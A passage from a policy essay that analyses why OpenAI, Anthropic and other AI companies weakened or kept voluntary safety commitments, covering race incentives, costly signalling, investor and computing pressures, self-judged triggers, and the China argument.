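The incentive to race explains well why Anthropic rewrote its policy and why companies adopted competitor clauses. These clauses put in writing a behaviour that Fernández Domingos and Han also studied in a mathematical model, where some players choose between safe and unsafe development according to what their opponent does. They found that competition can favour players who turn unsafe in this way. The incentive explains OpenAI's 2026 pauses less well, because the company slowed down when the race was unusually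 close. It doesn't explain OpenAI's silence about the Charter, since announcing that it had dropped the clause would not have delayed its work.

### Promises that cost little to break

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains what makes a promise believable. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that the sender can't back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. The report treats Anthropic's delay of the first Claude as a more effective signal than OpenAI's GPT-4 system card. Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote it, and it is probably the article that Sutskever remembered in his deposition.

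CSET distinguishes four ways of making a signal costly. The first, "tying hands", means making a commitment in front of an audience that can punish the sender for breaking it. OpenAI's Charter, the safety policies and the Seoul commitments are all examples. Audiences have punished companies very little. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause brought criticism, but investors valued the company at $800 billion two months later. A private assurance ties a company's hands even less. The agreements OpenAI's investors signed in 2019 didn't help either, since the investors would gain if the company broke its promise and kept competing.

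A company can also incur "sunk costs" at the outset, as Anthropic did by holding back Claude in 2022 and OpenAI did by slowing work on Astra. Such sacrifices are good evidence of what a company wanted at the time, but they do not stop it from acting differently later. They can also serve as advertising. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. By explaining why the model was dangerous, Anthropic also told customers and investors how capable it was.

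"Installment costs" are the future costs of keeping a promise, such as giving evaluators continuous access, waiting 14 days after training each new model, or continuing to use computing power for monitoring. Outsiders may notice if a company stops doing these things, which makes such promises harder to abandon quietly.

With the fourth kind, "reducible costs", the sender pays up front but can recover the expense over time. CSET's examples include investment in AI models that are easier to interpret. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work partly fits here, since customers want models that are secure and do what they ask. Spending that pays for itself shows less willingness to sacrifice, but a company is more likely to keep it up.

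Signals also differ in how easily a company can send them successfully without doing what they are supposed to indicate, which *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls fakeability. A company can fake a training delay fairly easily, because outsiders don't know when it had planned to begin. It would have more trouble fooling an evaluator who works in its offices and can read its internal messages.

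Most of the pledges that weakened relied on tied hands, as this theory predicts. But the theory is better at explaining why companies could drop their promises than why they wanted to. Anthropic could have abandoned the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024 with few consequences, but it kept paying for tests and safeguards into 2026 and beyond.

### Investors, computing bills and staff shares

Keeping a promise to pause became much more expensive as the companies grew. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made its promise in September 2023, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering in history, and that its market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion.

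The new shareholders have little direct power over Anthropic. They can sell their shares if they dislike a pause, but they can't prevent it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for investors, the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. On most other matters, the founders control 50.1% of the vote through a special share that gives them no financial return.

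Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that these public duties could lead some investors to discount the shares. Any such discount did not prevent a record offering, and the share price rose on the day Anthropic announced its training delay.

Computing bills are harder to avoid. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand before the offering. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about 12 years of sales, and it has to keep growing quickly to pay for them. It can afford to delay training for six weeks, but it might not be able to afford the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei thinks would help most, unless customers kept buying more of the existing models.

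The companies that supply computing power also profit from growth. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post from June 2026, argues that neither a lab's own policy nor its customers nor its computing partners can now hold it to a pause.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit evaluators but won't otherwise slow down alone. He adds that Anthropic itself says it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Five weeks after filing the prospectus, Anthropic went somewhat further than he had expected and briefly delayed training on its own.

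The prospectus might even make a longer pause easier to defend. In it, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that it may become less able to measure its models' alignment, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a disaster. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists these among the most striking warnings. An investor who bought shares after reading them would have trouble claiming surprise if the company stopped work to deal with the danger.

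Employees' shares create another pressure, because people whose savings depend on the share price have a reason to oppose a long stop. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*). When OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in November 2023, many expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, though they may also have just wanted Altman back. But an employee who has sold some shares can better afford to resign in protest.

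Rivalry increased the financial pressure in 2026. According to Jucan's *Război total* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each hurried to go public first because they believed the first to list would influence how investors saw both companies.

The need for money explains some earlier changes well, including the power over mergers that Microsoft reportedly obtained in 2019 and OpenAI's removal of its cap on returns in 2025. It explains Google DeepMind's behaviour less well, because Google was rich enough to wait longer than any competitor, yet Hassabis made having the best model an early priority. Financial need makes it harder to slow down, but laboratories without it have raced too.

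### Triggers that the company judges for itself

Under almost every promise, the company that made it decides whether the trigger has occurred. Companies tend to present their own results favourably. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outside researchers found declines in some safety measures despite a reassuring headline. One was that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. Anthropic did disclose the declines, and the researchers found comparable ones in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Companies may also judge in their own favour when deciding whether they have to stop.

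But companies have sometimes made judgments that went against their own interests. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards, and OpenAI slowed Astra, although neither had established that its model was dangerous enough to require this. Both companies' rules called for action if they could not rule out the danger.

Under OpenAI's Charter and version 3 of Anthropic's policy, uncertainty about a rival lets the company carry on. A vague trigger does less damage if the company has to stop when in doubt.

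Version 3 also replaced part of Anthropic's old promise with a requirement to publish "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which set out its plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments" and says it will openly grade its own progress. Outsiders can check a specific goal more easily than a vague promise, but a poor grade doesn't trigger any requirement to stop.

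### How well companies keep voluntary commitments

Research on other voluntary commitments supports the view that companies keep the ones that suit them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examines eight commitments that 15 AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and that Apple made in 2024. These included testing models, protecting their weights and publishing information about risks.

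The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from insiders. They searched for public documents from each company up to the end of 2024, and gave a point only if they found sufficient evidence. Two of them separately scored every company and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

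The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure fits the company scores they describe. Three companies scored two points out of three and two more must have scored one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

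These scores measure only what companies disclose. A company that protected its model weights well but kept its methods secret, perhaps for good security reasons, would score zero. A company could also earn a point while doing something that worked against the commitment. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

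Every company reported what its models could do, which the researchers attribute to market forces because such reports help sell a product. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check in which MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done after a year. It found progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and public reporting.

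None of the eight commitments required a company to delay a model or let a rival win, so OpenAI's score of 83% is weak evidence about whether it would keep a promise to stop. If anything, the low average is a reason for caution about such promises, because companies left even these fairly easy commitments half documented.

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments make future commitments specific, direct them at the companies they suit, and require public evidence that companies are keeping them. The 2023 commitments had no monitoring system. Their original version also covered only models more powerful than the frontier of the time, so it placed no obligations on companies that stayed behind the frontier.

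### The belief that only a leader can make AI safer

OpenAI's 2018 argument for staying at the cutting edge and Anthropic's later argument for leading can both make a company's leaders see breaking a promise as a duty. If only a leading company can influence how others build AI, a company that stops loses its power to do good. Anthropic used this argument to justify version 3 of its policy.

This belief fits Anthropic's record since 2024 better than a simple desire for money does. The company kept publishing safety research and giving evaluators access while it competed for the lead. The belief is also partly true, because researchers need access to powerful models to study some of their dangers.

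The belief that being in front helps a company study dangers and influence competitors justifies less than companies have used it to justify. A company close behind the leader can study almost the same dangers, and Amodei concedes that it can still influence its competitors. METR also influences companies without building any frontier models. To test the belief, outsiders would need to know which safety practices spread because Anthropic was in front and which would have spread anyway because they were published or required by law, but nobody appears to have measured this.

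OpenAI held the same belief in 2018 when it promised to step aside, so the belief alone doesn't prevent a company from making a demanding promise. It becomes a problem when the company can't recognise that it should give way. If each laboratory considers itself the responsible one, none of them has a reason to stop first.

### China as a reason not to stop

Amodei and other opponents of a pause argue that if American companies stop, China or another authoritarian state may build powerful AI first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view as a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whatever China does, because racing keeps it from falling behind if China races and gives it the lead if China holds back. The same is true for China, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

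Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute how supporters of racing value these outcomes. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that supporters may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. If they are right, even a purely self-interested country could be better off not racing. Their case is strongest if the main danger is losing control of AI, which would also harm the winner, and weaker if AI stays under control and gives its owner a decisive military advantage.

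The China argument explains why Amodei opposes a full pause and wants to keep controls on chip exports, but it explains few of the broken or weakened promises. OpenAI's founders worried that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. Anthropic cited other developers in general when it rewrote its policy, and Claude 3's main competitor was GPT-4. The Chinese company Zhipu AI also signed the Seoul commitments, making the same promise as its American rivals.

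Competition with China is also a better reason to avoid a long pause than a short one. If American companies were six months ahead of Chinese ones, they could all slow down by three months and still be ahead, without losing ground to each other. A company that refuses even a short joint pause must have another reason, such as fear of its American competitors or doubt that it could verify what they were doing.

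### Changed circumstances or bad faith

The charitable explanation is that the companies meant what they promised and then faced conditions they had not expected. Anthropic could reasonably have hoped in 2023 that governments would soon require its competitors to adopt similar safeguards. If it was counting on that, it had a real reason to reconsider when no federal rules came. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026) describes it as awkward that the company called for such rules and then loosened its own.

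Competition is a poor excuse, because it should not have surprised anyone. Armstrong and colleagues had described the problem in 2013. Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the 2019 paper explaining it for AI companies, had joined Anthropic well before the company published its first policy. A promise not to race is only useful when a company is tempted to race, so that temptation can't justify breaking it. Anthropic's better excuse was that its models were hard to test and secure.

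Accusing a company of bad faith means claiming that it never meant to keep its promise, or that it let people rely on the promise after deciding not to keep it. Alternatively, the company's leaders may have been sincere but never worked out what they could have to give up to keep it. Outsiders can be unable to tell these explanations apart for years.

Documents from the time of each promise would be the best evidence of whether it was sincere. Brockman's 2018 email, in which he called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool, shows that he saw the practical value of promising restraint, but he could have meant the promise too. A message saying that OpenAI would never apply the clause would be evidence of bad faith, but nobody has published one. For Anthropic, the most useful documents would be notes of what Amodei told Moskovitz and what he told other investors in the same months.

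The published versions don't show why Anthropic began drafting version 3, so the dates of internal decisions would also help. If Anthropic began because it expected to miss a safety requirement for a particular model, it was escaping the promise. Its explanation is more believable if it began earlier, before it expected any such problem.

A company that revises its rules honestly should sometimes make them stricter when that is inconvenient. Anthropic has done this with its reporting, and under version 3 it aims to have independent outsiders review its risk reports. But it has mostly loosened its rules on when it must stop. When OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework that made it slow Astra, outsiders can apply a similar test by checking whether the new rules would have required the same slowdown.

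Finally, an honest company tells the people who relied on its promise that it has changed its mind. Anthropic did this when it withdrew its promise to pause, which is the main reason to believe its explanation for that change, even though the change was also convenient. It did not do this when it gave up its intention to stay behind the frontier, and neither did OpenAI when it left the stop-and-assist clause out of its principles. Amodei fought in 2019 to keep that clause, which suggests that at least some of the people behind it were sincere. OpenAI's later silence is therefore better evidence of how its leaders saw the promise in 2026 than of what they intended in 2018.
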